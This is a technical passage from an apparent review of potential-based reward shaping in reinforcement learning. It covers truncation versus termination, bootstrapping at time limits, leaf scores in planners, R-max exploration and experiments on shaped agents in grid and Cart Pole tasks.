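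At γ = 0.99, this gives 31.3 for a cell two moves from the goal and 19.7 for a cell three moves away. Without a time limit, the correct values would be 47.5 and 46.0. The steep fall from 31.3 to 19.7 explains why the agent always headed for the nearer goal.

For a real deadline, the formula causes the opposite problem. Bootstrapping passes value back one step at a time, even to cells from which the agent can't reach a goal in time, so the agent starts trips it can't finish. Methods that wait for the complete return avoid this problem because they never substitute an estimate for a reward. But they can't learn a time-dependent policy if the agent doesn't observe the time.

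Another of the group's examples shows why the best action may change near a deadline. A car is in a queue, nine slots from an exit. Staying in the queue moves it forward with probability 0.5. Overtaking moves it forward with probability 0.8, but has a 0.1 probability of causing a crash that ends the episode. The only reward is 1 for reaching the exit.

With one slot left and one step to go, overtaking is better, since it succeeds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.5. If time is unlimited and there is no discounting, staying in the queue is better, because the car is certain to get out eventually. The agent that observed the remaining time learned to adjust its risks to that time and the remaining distance. The agents that didn't observe it learned a fixed mixture of overtaking and waiting for each position, which varied with the random seed.

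Pardo and colleagues then ran experiments on 19 simulated control tasks, with ten random seeds for each. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a policy alongside a *critic*, a network that estimates the value of each state. The time limit was 1,000 steps in most tasks and 50 in one. They compared standard PPO with a version that received the remaining time as an extra input, scaled from −1 to 1.

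With γ = 0.99, standard PPO often kept up at first and then levelled off, for example in tasks with walking robots. The likely reason is that a poor walker usually falls before the time limit. As the agent improves, more episodes reach the limit, and the critic is trained on very different returns from states that look the same. With γ = 1, standard PPO often became much worse, since without discounting the return depends heavily on the number of steps left. On Hopper with γ = 1, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright.

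This does not mean that every agent needs a clock to do well. Pardo and colleagues give several reasons why agents without one often perform adequately:

- the limit may be so long that the agent hardly ever reaches it;
- the observations may contain clues about the time, such as the distance travelled;
- the agent may rarely see the same state at different times;
- heavy discounting may make the later rewards unimportant.

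An agent with a memory can also count steps to some extent, although giving it the time directly is simpler. However, observations often omit the time. *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020) points out that its simulated control tasks, which are among the most widely used benchmarks in the field, are non-Markov because the observations don't include the number of steps remaining.

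### Evidence for bootstrapping at a truncation

Pardo and colleagues tested the remedy for truncations on Hopper and on Walker, a two-legged robot. They trained agents on episodes of at most 300 steps and evaluated them on episodes of up to a million. PPO with bootstrapping at the limit did far better than standard PPO, which they also trained with the usual limit of 1,000 steps. On Hopper, an agent that never trained for more than 200 steps at a time learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours of simulated time.

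They found a similar advantage in a task with no natural ending. The agent controlled a ball that had to push a cube to a target, after which the target moved to a new random position. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. Evaluation lasted 1,000 steps, so a good agent had to continue from one target to the next. The agent that bootstrapped reached many more targets than the one that treated step 50 as the end, which had no reason to value a good position for the next push.

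Their last experiment concerned *experience replay*, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. Zhang and Sutton had found that a large store could severely slow learning. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result over 30 seeds, using a grid from that earlier work with a penalty of 1 per step and a limit of 200 steps. When they bootstrapped at the limit, the agent learned much faster and the size of the store made almost no difference. They attribute the improvement to avoiding the effect of outdated endings. As the agent changes its behaviour, the limit cuts episodes in different places, so the stored endings no longer match what would happen now.

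The benefit extends beyond PPO. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) ran similar tests with TD3, an algorithm that learns from stored experience, and averaged ten runs for each setting. Bootstrapping at the 1,000-step limit significantly improved performance, especially for the four-legged robot Ant and the running robot HalfCheetah, which reach the limit more readily than the other robots. HalfCheetah has no rule that ends an episode after a fall, so its episodes end only at the time limit.

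This pattern is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because if bootstrapping helped for some unrelated reason, it would be unclear why the gains are largest where time limits are most common. Reda and colleagues caution that they used simple benchmarks and only one algorithm.

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, faced the problem when they trained thousands of simulated four-legged robots at once. A robot's episode ended when it fell or after 20 seconds (1,000 steps). They explain that the critic can learn to predict a fall from the robot's state but cannot predict a time-out, because the robot does not observe the time. Bootstrapping at time-outs raised the total reward by about 10–20% and reduced the critic's prediction error.

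Rudin and colleagues also suggest why earlier software often did not make the distinction. Many implementations seemed to rely on time-outs never happening, or happening only on the last step of a batch of experience, where the learner would bootstrap anyway. This no longer held with thousands of robots, because each one contributed only a short stretch of experience per update, so a single episode spanned many batches.

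These experiments changed how the learner valued the last state, but none compared keeping that state's potential with setting it to zero. They support bootstrapping at truncations, while the argument for also keeping the potential comes from the algebra.

### Current practice

Recent work mostly treats training limits as truncations. In *Learning to Walk With Less* (2025), which trains four-legged robots, an episode that reaches the step limit counts as a time-out. An episode fails only if a part of the robot other than its feet touches the ground. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic, Franz and colleagues, 2026) describes bootstrapping at time limits, but not at true endings, as standard for algorithms that learn from stored experience.

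Software increasingly distinguishes termination from truncation too. *rl-triton* (2026) describes a library of fast routines for assigning credit for later rewards to earlier actions. At both kinds of ending, the library stops credit from passing into the next episode. It sets the next state's value to zero for a termination and uses a continuation value supplied by the caller for a truncation. If the caller takes that value from a critic trained on shaped rewards, the last shaping reward should include the usual potential.

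*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls the distinction the most consequential implementation detail, citing Pardo and colleagues. Their experiments show that the detail can matter a great deal, but they do not compare it with other details. It will matter less in tasks where agents seldom reach the limit.

Bootstrapping works well only with a reliable estimate of the last state's value. If all episodes start in the same place and stop early, the agent may never see what lies beyond the states where the limit usually cuts it off, and its estimates there will be guesses. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states so that the agent also visits those regions.

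*Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) takes another approach. Instead of estimating the missing rewards, it lets episodes run past the nominal limit until the rewards still missing are too small to matter. If no reward exceeds r_max in size and an episode runs for n extra steps, the error in the return from any step before the nominal limit is at most

r_max γ^n/(1 − γ).

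For the workshop robot, which earns 0.1 per step, keeping this error below 0.1 at γ = 0.99 takes 459 extra steps, which is a lot for a task with a nominal limit of 100. The learner sums real rewards up to the extended limit and adds no estimate there, so the designer should set the potential to zero at that point. Keeping the north workshop's potential of 8 would add as much as 0.08 more to the error. At the nominal limit, the robot continues working and the potential keeps its usual value.

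## When do designers keep the end-state term on purpose?

Designers of some planners and exploring agents keep the end-state term because these systems need information about which stopping points are promising. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) describes a zero potential at terminal states as the only requirement that finite episodes place on shaping, but setting the last potential to zero discards that information.

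### Planning a few steps ahead

An *online planner* makes a new plan before each action instead of working out a whole policy in advance. It builds a tree of possible futures from its current state and takes the first action of the best plan it finds. The tree grows exponentially with depth, so a planner that has to respond quickly limits the tree to a fixed number of steps, its horizon H. It ignores any reward beyond the tree's last states, or *leaves*.

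This makes the planner short-sighted. Suppose an agent is one move from an exit that gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Three moves away in the other direction is a valuable rock, and sampling it also gives 10. At γ = 0.95, leaving at once is worth 10, while sampling the rock and then returning to the exit is worth 8.57 + 6.98 ≈ 15.56. But the search tree of a planner with H = 2 doesn't reach the rock, so the planner compares 10 with 0 and leaves.

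The usual remedy is to add a score L(s) at each leaf, as a guess at the rewards beyond it. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2011), in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, trace this idea to Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess programs and prove that it is equivalent to potential-based shaping. If R is the task return up to the horizon, a planner with leaf scores maximises

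R + γ^H L(s_H).

A planner that uses L as a shaping potential maximises

R + γ^H L(s_H) − L(s₀).

Every plan in the tree starts from s₀, so both planners rank the plans in the same order. The end-state term is the leaf score. If the designer set the potential to zero at every leaf, shaping would subtract the same L(s₀) from every plan's return, and a planner that searches the complete tree would act as it does without shaping.

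The ideal leaf score is V*. After two moves towards the rock, the rest of the trip is worth 17.24. Discounted by 0.95², this gives 15.56, the full value of the trip, so the planner now goes to the rock. Keeping the potential at a cut without bootstrapping misled the workshop robot, but it works here because the potential equals the missing value. The exit is a true terminal state, so its score should still be zero.

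A bad leaf score can mislead the planner at every step. Suppose the designer gives every leaf inside the grid a score of 12 to discourage early exits. Staying for two more steps then scores 0.95² × 12 = 10.83, which beats leaving. But the agent makes the same comparison after it has sampled the rock, so it never leaves. Each new tree moves the horizon further away, so the agent may never receive the rewards that the score represents.

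If the leaf score is within ε of V* at every state, the planner's estimate of each action's value is within γ^H ε of the truth. A single decision therefore loses at most 2γ^H ε, and the losses over an endless task total at most 2γ^H ε/(1 − γ). For ε = 1 and γ = 0.95, this bound is about 36 with a horizon of 2 and about 3 with a horizon of 50.

### Scoring beliefs

Many planning problems are *partially observable Markov decision processes* (POMDPs), in which the agent cannot observe the full state. The agent plans with a *belief*, which gives the probability of each possible state given its past actions and observations. In RockSample, a standard test problem, an agent moves around a grid containing rocks of unknown quality. It earns 10 for sampling a good rock, loses 10 for sampling a bad one, and earns 10 for leaving the grid. It can check a rock from a distance, but closer readings are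 more accurate.

*Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs* (Eck, Soh and colleagues, 2013) extended shaping to online planning in POMDPs by assigning potentials to beliefs. The shaping reward for a change of belief from b to b′ is γΦ(b′) − Φ(b), and the end-state term γ^H Φ(b_H) scores the last belief in each plan.

One option is to average the potentials of the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) does this for an agent that must infer its progress through a task from unreliable signals. However, averaging does not reward gathering information. Suppose a rock is equally likely to be good or bad, with a potential of 10 if it is good and 0 if it is bad, so the average is 5. A reading that is right 90% of the time changes this average to 9 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected average is still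 5.

The reading is still useful. Without it, sampling the rock is worth 0 on average. After a favourable reading, sampling is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, and after an unfavourable one the agent can leave the rock alone. The two readings are equally likely, so the reading is worth 4 before discounting.

A potential can instead measure certainty, for example with the negative entropy of the belief, Σ b(s) ln b(s). In the example, the reading raises this from −0.693 to −0.325. Fischer and Taş (2020), in *Information Particle Filter Tree*, argue that such measures are reasonable substitutes for V*, which also tends to be higher when the agent has more information. But certainty about an irrelevant fact raises the potential as much as certainty about a useful one.

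Eck and colleagues tested three potentials on RockSample, using a planner that built the complete tree up to a short horizon:

- TopBelief measured how certain the agent was.
- ClosestDistance favoured being near a rock whose quality was still uncertain.
- NoExit favoured becoming certain about the rocks before leaving the grid.

At the shortest horizons, the planner earned more task reward with any of the three potentials than without shaping, and it never did significantly worse at longer horizons. NoExit produced by far the largest gain. Without it, the short-sighted planner took the certain reward of 10 for leaving whenever it could. Eck and colleagues designed NoExit to prevent this mistake, so its success shows how much a well-chosen potential can help, but an arbitrary one may not help as much.

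In the same paper, they wrote that optimising the shaped reward still optimises the original one. This cannot be true at the short horizons where they found gains, because a planner that searched the complete tree would have earned the same task reward on average if shaping had not changed its choices. The gains therefore depend on policy invariance failing. Grześ points out that their 2016 theorem restores invariance only as the horizon approaches infinity.

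Fischer and Taş used certainty potentials in a Monte Carlo tree search, which samples possible futures instead of listing them all. Their search assigns no further value at its maximum depth but keeps the potential there. They report that rewarding information gain greatly improved performance in problems that require gathering information. They expect the resulting policy to be optimal for the unshaped endless task. With a fixed search depth, however, that expectation is justified only if the end-state term is too small to change the choice of action.

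They tried an undiscounted version of the reward as well, I(b′) − I(b), where I measures certainty. This is not potential-based when γ is below 1. If N steps lead from belief b₀ to belief b_N, the rewards add up to

γ^(N−1) I(b_N) − I(b₀) + (1 − γ)[I(b₁) + γI(b₂) + … + γ^(N−2) I(b_(N−1))].

The bracketed term depends on how early the agent becomes certain, and it remains however long the horizon is, so this version can change the best policy even in an endless task.

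Kim et al. (2015), in *Reward Shaping for Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, applied potentials to a related problem, in which the agent is uncertain about how the environment works. They added the potentials, which needed no prior knowledge of the environment, to a real-time search and reported significantly better learning on standard benchmarks.

### Leaf scores and designed rewards

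A leaf score can affect a plan only through the state where the plan ends. Sorg and colleagues compared leaf scores with letting the designer change the reward for any move. By the equation above, every leaf score has an equivalent reward function, but some reward functions have no equivalent leaf score. Suppose two routes of equal length lead from the same start to the same leaf, and one passes along the edge of a pit. A leaf score adds the same amount to both routes, while a designed reward can penalise only the dangerous one.

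This extra freedom does not help a planner that searches the complete tree with an accurate model. Its only error is leaving out the reward beyond the horizon, and using V* as the leaf score corrects that completely. Most practical planners also make errors inside the tree. *Sparse Sampling* randomly samples only a few next states for each action, which makes its estimates noisy, and taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to overstate the value. *UCT* samples one path at a time and gradually concentrates on actions that have given high returns. Its early paths include poor actions, which lower its estimates.

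Sorg and colleagues tested both planners on random 5-by-5 mazes with eight pits. The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and it returned to the start after reaching the goal or falling into a pit. An algorithm called PGRD tuned either a leaf score for every state or a reward for every move to increase the reward from the real task.

When Sparse Sampling drew two next states per action, tuned rewards outperformed leaf scores at every depth from one to four, averaged over 100 trials. With UCT, in a version of the maze where moves never failed, tuned rewards came close to optimal behaviour at all tested depths up to 15. Leaf scores became less helpful as the trees grew. A Sparse Sampling planner that used V* as its leaf score did better at depth one than at depth three, because the deeper tree contained more sampling errors. A longer horizon reduces the influence of a bad potential,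 but it does not necessarily improve a planner that searches the tree imperfectly.

Designed rewards also have disadvantages. A table of rewards for every state, action and next state has many more entries to tune than a table of leaf scores, and the agents took tens of thousands of steps to tune theirs in a very small maze. A general reward has no guarantee of policy invariance, even with an infinite horizon. In these experiments, the task reward guided the tuning, but a designer who chose such rewards by hand would not have that protection.

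### Exploring unknown states with R-max

The R-max algorithm learns a model of its environment by counting what happens after each action. Until the agent has tried an action often enough, R-max marks the result as *unknown* and models the action as leading to an imaginary state worth Vmax, the largest possible return. The agent then follows the best plan in this partly imaginary model. The plan either leads somewhere unknown, where the agent learns more, or relies on parts of the environment that the agent has already learned.

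Algorithms of this family, known as PAC-MDP algorithms, rely on this optimism to guarantee that, with high probability, they act nearly optimally on all but a limited number of steps. A shaping reward that makes unknown states look too bad could break the guarantee, because the agent might never visit them.

Grześ noticed that an unknown state is an end state from the planner's point of view, even in an endless task. The plan stops there and collects Vmax in place of all later rewards. Suppose it reaches its first unknown state, s_N, after N moves. If R is the discounted task reward along the way, the planner's unshaped return is R + γ^N Vmax. The shaping rewards telescope as usual, so the shaped return is

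R + γ^N [Vmax + Φ(s_N)] − Φ(s₀).

If true end states have a potential of zero, shaping adds only −Φ(s₀) for a plan that stays among known states, because the potentials of all other known states cancel. Only the potentials of unknown states can change where the agent explores. If the designer set these to zero too, even a very informative potential would have no effect on R-max.

Suppose Vmax is 1, γ is 0.99 and the agent can reach unknown state A in five moves or unknown state B in ten, with no reward on the way. Without shaping, A is worth 0.951 and B is worth 0.904, so the agent explores A first. If the designer gives B a potential of 0.1 because it is closer to the likely goal, B's value rises to 0.995 and the agent goes there first. Once the agent has learned enough about B, it becomes a known state and its potential cancels like the others, so the end-state term no longer affects how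 the planner values B.

Asmuth, Littman and Zinkov had earlier combined shaping with model-based learning in *Potential-Based Shaping in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2008). According to Grześ, they required the potential to be *admissible*, meaning that Φ(s) must be at least V*(s) in every state. *Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* describes the use of admissible heuristics in R-max as a well-known method and credits it to them. But admissible potentials can be hard to find because the designer does not know V*.

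Grześ replaced this requirement with three weaker conditions:

- unknown states have potentials of zero or more;
- known terminal states have a potential of zero;
- all other states can have any potential.

The proof starts with a potential of zero in every unknown state, which leaves the optimistic policy of ordinary R-max unchanged. Raising the potential of an unknown state can only increase the returns of plans that lead there, so the planner remains optimistic.

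The derivation is correct, and the condition on unknown states is stricter than it needs to be. Adding the starting potential back shows that the planner treats an unknown state as worth Vmax + Φ(s_N). For this to be optimistic, it is enough that

Φ(s_N) ≥ V*(s_N) − Vmax.

The right-hand side is never positive, so some negative potentials are safe. If Vmax is 1 and the state's true value is 0.6, a potential of −0.3 still leads the agent to overestimate the state. If the true value is 0.9, the same potential leads the agent to value the state at only 0.7. An agent one move away that already knows a route worth 0.8 would never try the state, although moving there would be worth 0.891. Since designers do not know V*, requiring non-negative potentials is a sensible rule. A potential of minus the distance to the goal breaks this rule, but adding a large enough constant for the unknown states fixes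 it.

Grześ's explanation of why Asmuth and colleagues had to require admissibility is less convincing than his own derivation. He writes that they mistakenly added γ^N Vmax to the shaped return, but an extra positive term would make unknown states more attractive, and so make optimism easier to preserve.

Admissibility becomes necessary if the planner gives unknown states a shaped value of 0 instead of Vmax. Their value in the original task is then Φ(s_N) alone, which must be at least V*(s_N). This variant can greatly reduce exploration. An unknown state with an admissible potential of 0.3 is valued at 0.3, so an agent that already knows a route worth 0.9 can ignore it. Under Grześ's conditions with Vmax = 1, the same state is valued at 1.3.

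Non-negative potentials can therefore cause unnecessary exploration. Suppose the agent knows a route worth 0.9, and an unknown state is 20 moves away, again with no reward on the way. At γ = 0.99, that state is worth at most 0.818 from the agent's current position, so ordinary R-max does not explore it. A potential of 0.5 raises its apparent value to 1.227, so the agent goes there even though the known route is better. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves optimism, but not that it speeds up learning, and Grześ does not test it experimentally.

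### Exploring with one learner and keeping another

R-max has a built-in incentive to explore, but most learning algorithms do not. In *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping*, Cipollone and colleagues argue that zero end potentials are a poor choice for algorithms without this incentive when the only reward is at a distant goal. With zero end potentials, the shaping rewards in an episode that runs out of time add up to −Φ(s₀) wherever the agent stopped, so an agent that nearly reached the goal gets the same return as one that never left the first room.

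Their potentials come from a simplified version of the task, such as a map with one state per room. The agent first solves the simplified task, and each room's value becomes the potential of every cell in it. Their main test is the eight-room task described earlier, with γ = 0.98 and a 70-step limit. The map has its own discount factor of 0.9. If moves on the map never failed, a room one move from the goal would have a potential of 1, a room two moves away 0.9 and a room four moves away 0.729. Apart from the shared −Φ(s₀), a failed episode's return would be 0.219 if it stopped two rooms from the goal and 0.177 if it stopped four rooms away. With zero end potentials, both would be 0.

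The argument holds for whole episodes, but ordinary shaping gives more guidance than it implies. Q-learning updates its estimates after each step, and the agent gets a positive shaping reward for moving into a better room, whatever happens later. Wiewiora showed that this guidance is equivalent to starting with better estimates, and it fades as the agent replaces those estimates with what it has learned. If designers keep the end-state term, the agent continues to prefer promising rooms, even if it has never reached the goal.

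The price is a biased objective, so Cipollone and colleagues use two learners:

1. The exploring learner chooses an action, with some randomness.
2. The environment returns the task reward r and the next state.
3. The exploring learner updates its estimates using r + F, with the last potential kept.
4. The other learner updates its estimates from the same step, using r alone.
5. After training, the method outputs the policy of the learner that used r alone.

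The shaped task is called the *biased MDP*. When a task has several simplified versions, the agent works from the simplest to the most detailed. At each level, the learner that used the reward r alone supplies the potentials for the next, so the bias does not pass between levels.

The method needs an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn the best policy from actions that another policy chose. Cipollone and colleagues prove that the output policy converges to an optimal one as the number of steps approaches infinity. Their proof assumes that the algorithm learns the optimal policy from any exploration that always gives every action a positive probability in every state. The exploring learner's data meets this condition, and both tasks have the same states and actions. The result holds however poor the potential is, but a misleading potential can make learning very slow.

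The experiments did not always meet this condition. The probability of a random action fell to 0 by the end of training in a smaller task with four rooms, but only to 0.1 in the eight-room task.

Cipollone and colleagues also bound the *exploration loss*, the most value that an agent could lose in any state by following the biased task's best policy in the original task. With n rooms on the map, the bound is

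2n(ε + γν)/(1 − γ)².

Here ν measures how much value varies among the cells through which the agent can enter a room, and ε measures how differently the two best policies move between rooms. In the eight-room task, each pair of connected rooms has a single connecting cell, so ν is 0. With n = 8 and γ = 0.98, the bound is 40,000ε. No policy can lose more than 1 in this task, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.000025. The bound shows what makes a good map, but in practice it guarantees almost nothing about the size of the loss.

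The bias is milder than this suggests. The goal has a potential of 0, because no reward follows it, and no other potential exceeds 1. An episode that reaches the goal on step N earns γ^(N−1) from the task, which is at least 0.248 with a limit of 70 steps. An episode that runs out of time gets at most 0.243 from the end-state term. Every success therefore scores higher than every failure, and earlier successes score higher than later ones. Keeping the term can change how two policies rank only if at least one of them sometimes fails.

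In the four-room task, all the tested methods learned without much difficulty. In the eight-room task, plain Q-learning did not find a good policy within 300,000 steps. The two-learner method did, and it was faster than Delayed Q-learning, which has a formal guarantee on the amount of experience it needs. The comparison is based on the number of steps spent solving the map, and each result is an average of ten runs.

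Cipollone and colleagues then compared keeping the end-state potential with setting it to zero, leaving all other potentials the same. In both cases they evaluated the learner that used r alone, again over ten runs. It learned noticeably faster when they kept the end-state potential. This is the most direct evidence that the end-state term can help exploration, although it comes from a single map.

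The result may also depend on what the exploring learner did at the time limit, which their description does not specify. If it bootstrapped there, the zero-potential version would have been at a disadvantage because it was penalised for stopping in a promising state, whereas the version that kept its potentials would have had no bias at the time limit.

The agent also received maps with connections that did not exist in the real task. Learning slowed as the errors increased, but the agent still found the desired policy. A wrong map is less dangerous here than for a short-sighted planner, because the learner that produces the final policy never receives the misleading rewards.

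The second learner may not always be worth the extra computation. In the comparison by Canonaco and colleagues described earlier, a single learner did better on the eight-room task, which is consistent with the small bias calculated above. The second learner would matter much more in a task where failure could bring more reward than success.

Cipollone and colleagues' largest experiment did not use this protection in its reported results. A simulated robot with continuous movement had to visit two rooms in sequence and interact with anyone inside if the door was open. Over five runs, a neural-network agent learned faster with shaping than without it. However, these results are for the exploring learner's policy, which was trained on the biased reward. Discounting at γ = 0.99 over the 200-step limit reduces the last potential to 13% of its size, so the bias may have been small.

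The end-state term is safest when it affects only where an agent searches. In R-max it disappears as unknown states become known, and in the two-learner method it never reaches the learner that produces the final policy. An online planner uses the same score to guide its search and choose its actions, so it needs either a horizon long enough to make the term negligible or a potential close to V*.

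## What distortions have been observed in trained agents?

Shaping can leave a trained agent with a bad policy in two ways. The end-state term can make a worse policy optimal, as in the two-goal example, so that even a perfect learner would learn it. The shaping rewards can also keep the agent from finding the best policy even when that policy is unchanged. Correcting the end potential helps only in the first case. In most of the failures researchers have measured in agents with potential-based shaping, the best policy had not changed.

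### 160 runs on two grids

The most detailed measurements come from the lava grid. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained PPO agents there and on a second 9×9 grid, where an ordinary wall with one gap replaces the lava. On the wall grid, an episode can end only at the goal or at the 324-step limit. Both grids have a new layout each episode. The agent has no memory and sees either a 7×7 or a 5×5 patch of cells.

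Each condition had ten runs of 3 million steps with different random seeds, for 160 runs in total. The conditions differed only in the reward and the size of the view. The two main potentials were minus the length of the shortest walkable path to the goal and minus the straight-line distance to it, both scaled to −1 at the start. The potential is zero at the goal and in the lava, so the end-state term comes only from the potential at the time limit, which is too heavily discounted to explain a large failure.

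They pre-registered their planned comparisons by publishing them before the runs. The main measure was the area under the success curve (AUC), roughly the average success rate over training. On the lava grid, the shortest-path potential raised the AUC by 0.27 with the 7×7 view and by 0.35 with the 5×5 view, compared with no shaping. The 7×7 result is borderline (p = 0.0499 after correction for multiple comparisons), while the 5×5 result is clearer (p = 0.007). The straight-line potential made no detectable difference on this grid.

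On the wall grid with the 5×5 view, the straight-line potential lowered the AUC by 0.12 (p = 0.002). This is the study's only pre-registered evidence that a potential satisfying the theorem did harm. The potential delayed learning, but all ten agents still learned the task, and their final success rate was 0.93, compared with 0.96 without shaping.

The study's results on lava deaths and failed runs are exploratory. Khabibullaev and Dandekar report them without a planned test and do not present them as established findings.

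### A reward for stepping into lava

When the potential is zero at every true ending and negative elsewhere, the last shaping reward, −Φ(s), is positive whether the agent enters the goal or lava from s. Halfway along the path, the potential is about −0.5, so stepping into lava earns a shaping reward of about 0.5. The best step forward earns only about 0.12 with the straight-line potential and about 0.09 with the shortest-path potential.

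Stepping into lava is still never the best choice. The discounted shaping rewards add up to 1 whether an episode ends in lava or reaches the goal. An agent that steps into lava collects the rest of that total at once, while one that walks on to the goal collects it gradually and also gets the task reward.

*Reward Machines* (2020) gives a similar example, in which an agent has to fetch coffee and fails if it breaks a decoration. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of zero at every ending, breaking a decoration earns a shaping reward of 0.9 before the agent has the coffee and 1.0 afterwards. Completing the task from the same point earns the same shaping reward plus the task reward, so it remains the better choice. The paper calls the reward for breaking decorations an unfortunate side effect but says there is no apparent way to give good and bad endings different potentials.

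A designer can avoid rewarding bad endings by making the potentials of non-terminal states positive but not too large. The method in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* keeps them between 0 and 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The agent then receives a penalty of up to 0.9 for ending anywhere else, but still receives at least 0.1 for reaching the goal.

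Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that agents shaped with their negative potentials would die more often early in training, before learning the value of the alternatives to lava. The table gives the share of episodes that ended in lava during the first 500,000 steps, and the results at the end of training.

| View | Added reward | Early deaths | Final success | Runs that never learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
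| 7×7 | None | 0.225 | 0.76 | 1 of 10 |
| 7×7 | Shortest-path potential | 0.289 | 0.93 | 0 of 10 |
| 7×7 | Straight-line potential | 0.533 | 0.61 | 3 of 10 |
| 5×5 | None | 0.187 | 0.71 | 2 of 10 |
| 5×5 | Shortest-path potential | 0.430 | 0.89 | 0 of 10 |
| 5×5 | Straight-line potential | 0.582 | 0.71 | 1 of 10 |

Shaped agents died more often than unshaped agents with both potentials and both views, as predicted. For the straight-line potential with the 5×5 view, the 95% interval for the increase is 0.30 to 0.48, so chance is unlikely to explain it. But early deaths predict the final result poorly, since with the 5×5 view, agents with the shortest-path potential died more than twice as often as unshaped agents early on and still ended up more successful.

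### Does the last reward explain the deaths?

The reward for entering lava does not seem to be the whole cause of the deaths, since the two potentials should then have led to similar numbers of them. Halfway to the goal, stepping into lava earns 0.41 more than the best safe step under the shortest-path potential and 0.38 more under the straight-line potential. Despite its slightly stronger incentive, the shortest-path potential raised the death rate by only 0.06 with the 7×7 view, while the straight-line potential raised it by 0.31.

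Much of the difference probably comes from where each potential leads the agent. Suppose the agent is in the same row as the goal and four cells away from it, with lava directly ahead and the gap three rows up. Under the straight-line potential, the agent earns 0.47 for stepping into lava and −0.01 for moving up towards the gap, and no safe move earns a meaningful reward. Under the shortest-path potential, it earns even more for stepping into lava, 0.83, but it also earns 0.09 for moving towards the gap. It therefore has a reason to leave, and it would have had little reason to go so far past the gap.

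Agents with the shortest-path potential also learned to cross sooner, so they spent less of the first 500,000 steps making beginners' mistakes. Counting deaths per episode gives more weight to periods when an agent dies quickly, because an agent that dies every 10 steps finishes 32 episodes in the time a wandering agent takes to finish one.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar also tried to steer agents away from lava by lowering the straight-line potential by 0.118 on every cell next to it. An agent loses about 0.117 on entering such a cell, but if it then steps into the lava, it earns 0.118 more than it would have without this change. With the 7×7 view, the early death rate was 0.563, slightly higher than without the change, and the AUC hardly changed. The lowest death rate, 0.077, came from the progress bonus that was not potential-based, but those agents spent nearly every episode going round in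 loops and were no more cautious.

A more direct test would add 1 to the potential of every non-terminal cell, which would reverse the sign of the last reward. The reward for stepping into lava halfway to the goal would then be −0.5 instead of 0.5, and the best policy would hardly change. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents with this shift, but only on the wall grid, which has no lava.

Müller and Kudenko made this kind of comparison in Cart Pole, where a moving cart has to balance a pole. The agent earns 1 per step until the pole tips too far, the cart leaves its track or 500 steps have passed. At γ = 0.99, a shift of b = 1 adds 1 to the reward for each ordinary step and 100 to the last, even if the agent has just dropped the pole. The shift does not change the best policy, but at every positive shift they tried, the agents' evaluation scores stayed close to zero. With a shift of zero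 or less, agents learned faster than without shaping and reached a better policy.

The Cart Pole experiment is better evidence than the lava deaths that a reward for bad endings can mislead a learner, because only the constant varied. It isn't conclusive either, since the shift also raises the reward for ordinary steps, which by itself discourages exploration.

### Failed runs with high scores

On the wall grid with the 5×5 view, 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned. The agents moved in loops, and almost every training episode reached the time limit. Their total undiscounted reward in a timed-out episode was between 2.51 and 2.77, while an episode that reached the goal gave 2.11 to 2.14, so shaping seems to have made looping the best policy.

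The extra reward comes from the shaping reward for staying in place, −(1 − γ)Φ(s), which is positive when the potential is negative. Nine moves from the goal, the potential is −0.75, so the agent earns 0.0075 for each step it stays there, or 2.43 over 324 steps. It also earns 0.25 for getting that close, for a total of 2.68, which is well within the range that Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured.

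PPO's objective is discounted, however, which reverses the order. At γ = 0.99, looping nine moves away from the goal yields a discounted total of about 0.97 in shaping rewards. Reaching the goal in 20 steps yields about 1.78, including the task reward, so the best policy is still to go to the goal.

The undiscounted totals might still affect learning. Khabibullaev and Dandekar point out that PPO never uses the return of a whole episode directly. The training code rescales the rewards, and PPO then learns from single rewards and from sums that give most weight to the next few steps. Small rewards for standing still could therefore trap an agent that has not yet found the goal.

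To test this idea, they ran ten more agents with the potential raised by 1 everywhere except at the goal, so that standing still gave a small negative shaping reward instead of a small positive one. In the eight runs that learned, the undiscounted shaping rewards added up to between −0.61 and −0.85 in timed-out episodes and between −0.10 and −0.16 in successful ones. The reversal worked as intended, but the other two agents still never learned, and the agents' final policies looped about as often as before.

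The shift also gave the step into the goal a shaping reward of −0.92, which cancelled most of the reward for success. After 500,000 steps, 5 of the 10 agents still succeeded in fewer than 5% of training episodes, compared with 3 of 10 before the shift.

The rewards for standing still therefore do not fully explain the failures. Ten runs are too few to tell whether the shift lowered the failure rate slightly or had no effect. Even the original contrast is weak. Three of the ten shaped agents failed and none of the ten unshaped ones did, but if shaping made no difference, three failures would all fall in the same group about one time in five. Khabibullaev and Dandekar suggest two other possible causes but tested neither. The critic may be unable to learn V − Φ from a small view, because the potential depends on a position that the agent cannot see. Rescaling the rewards may also interfere with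 the shaping.

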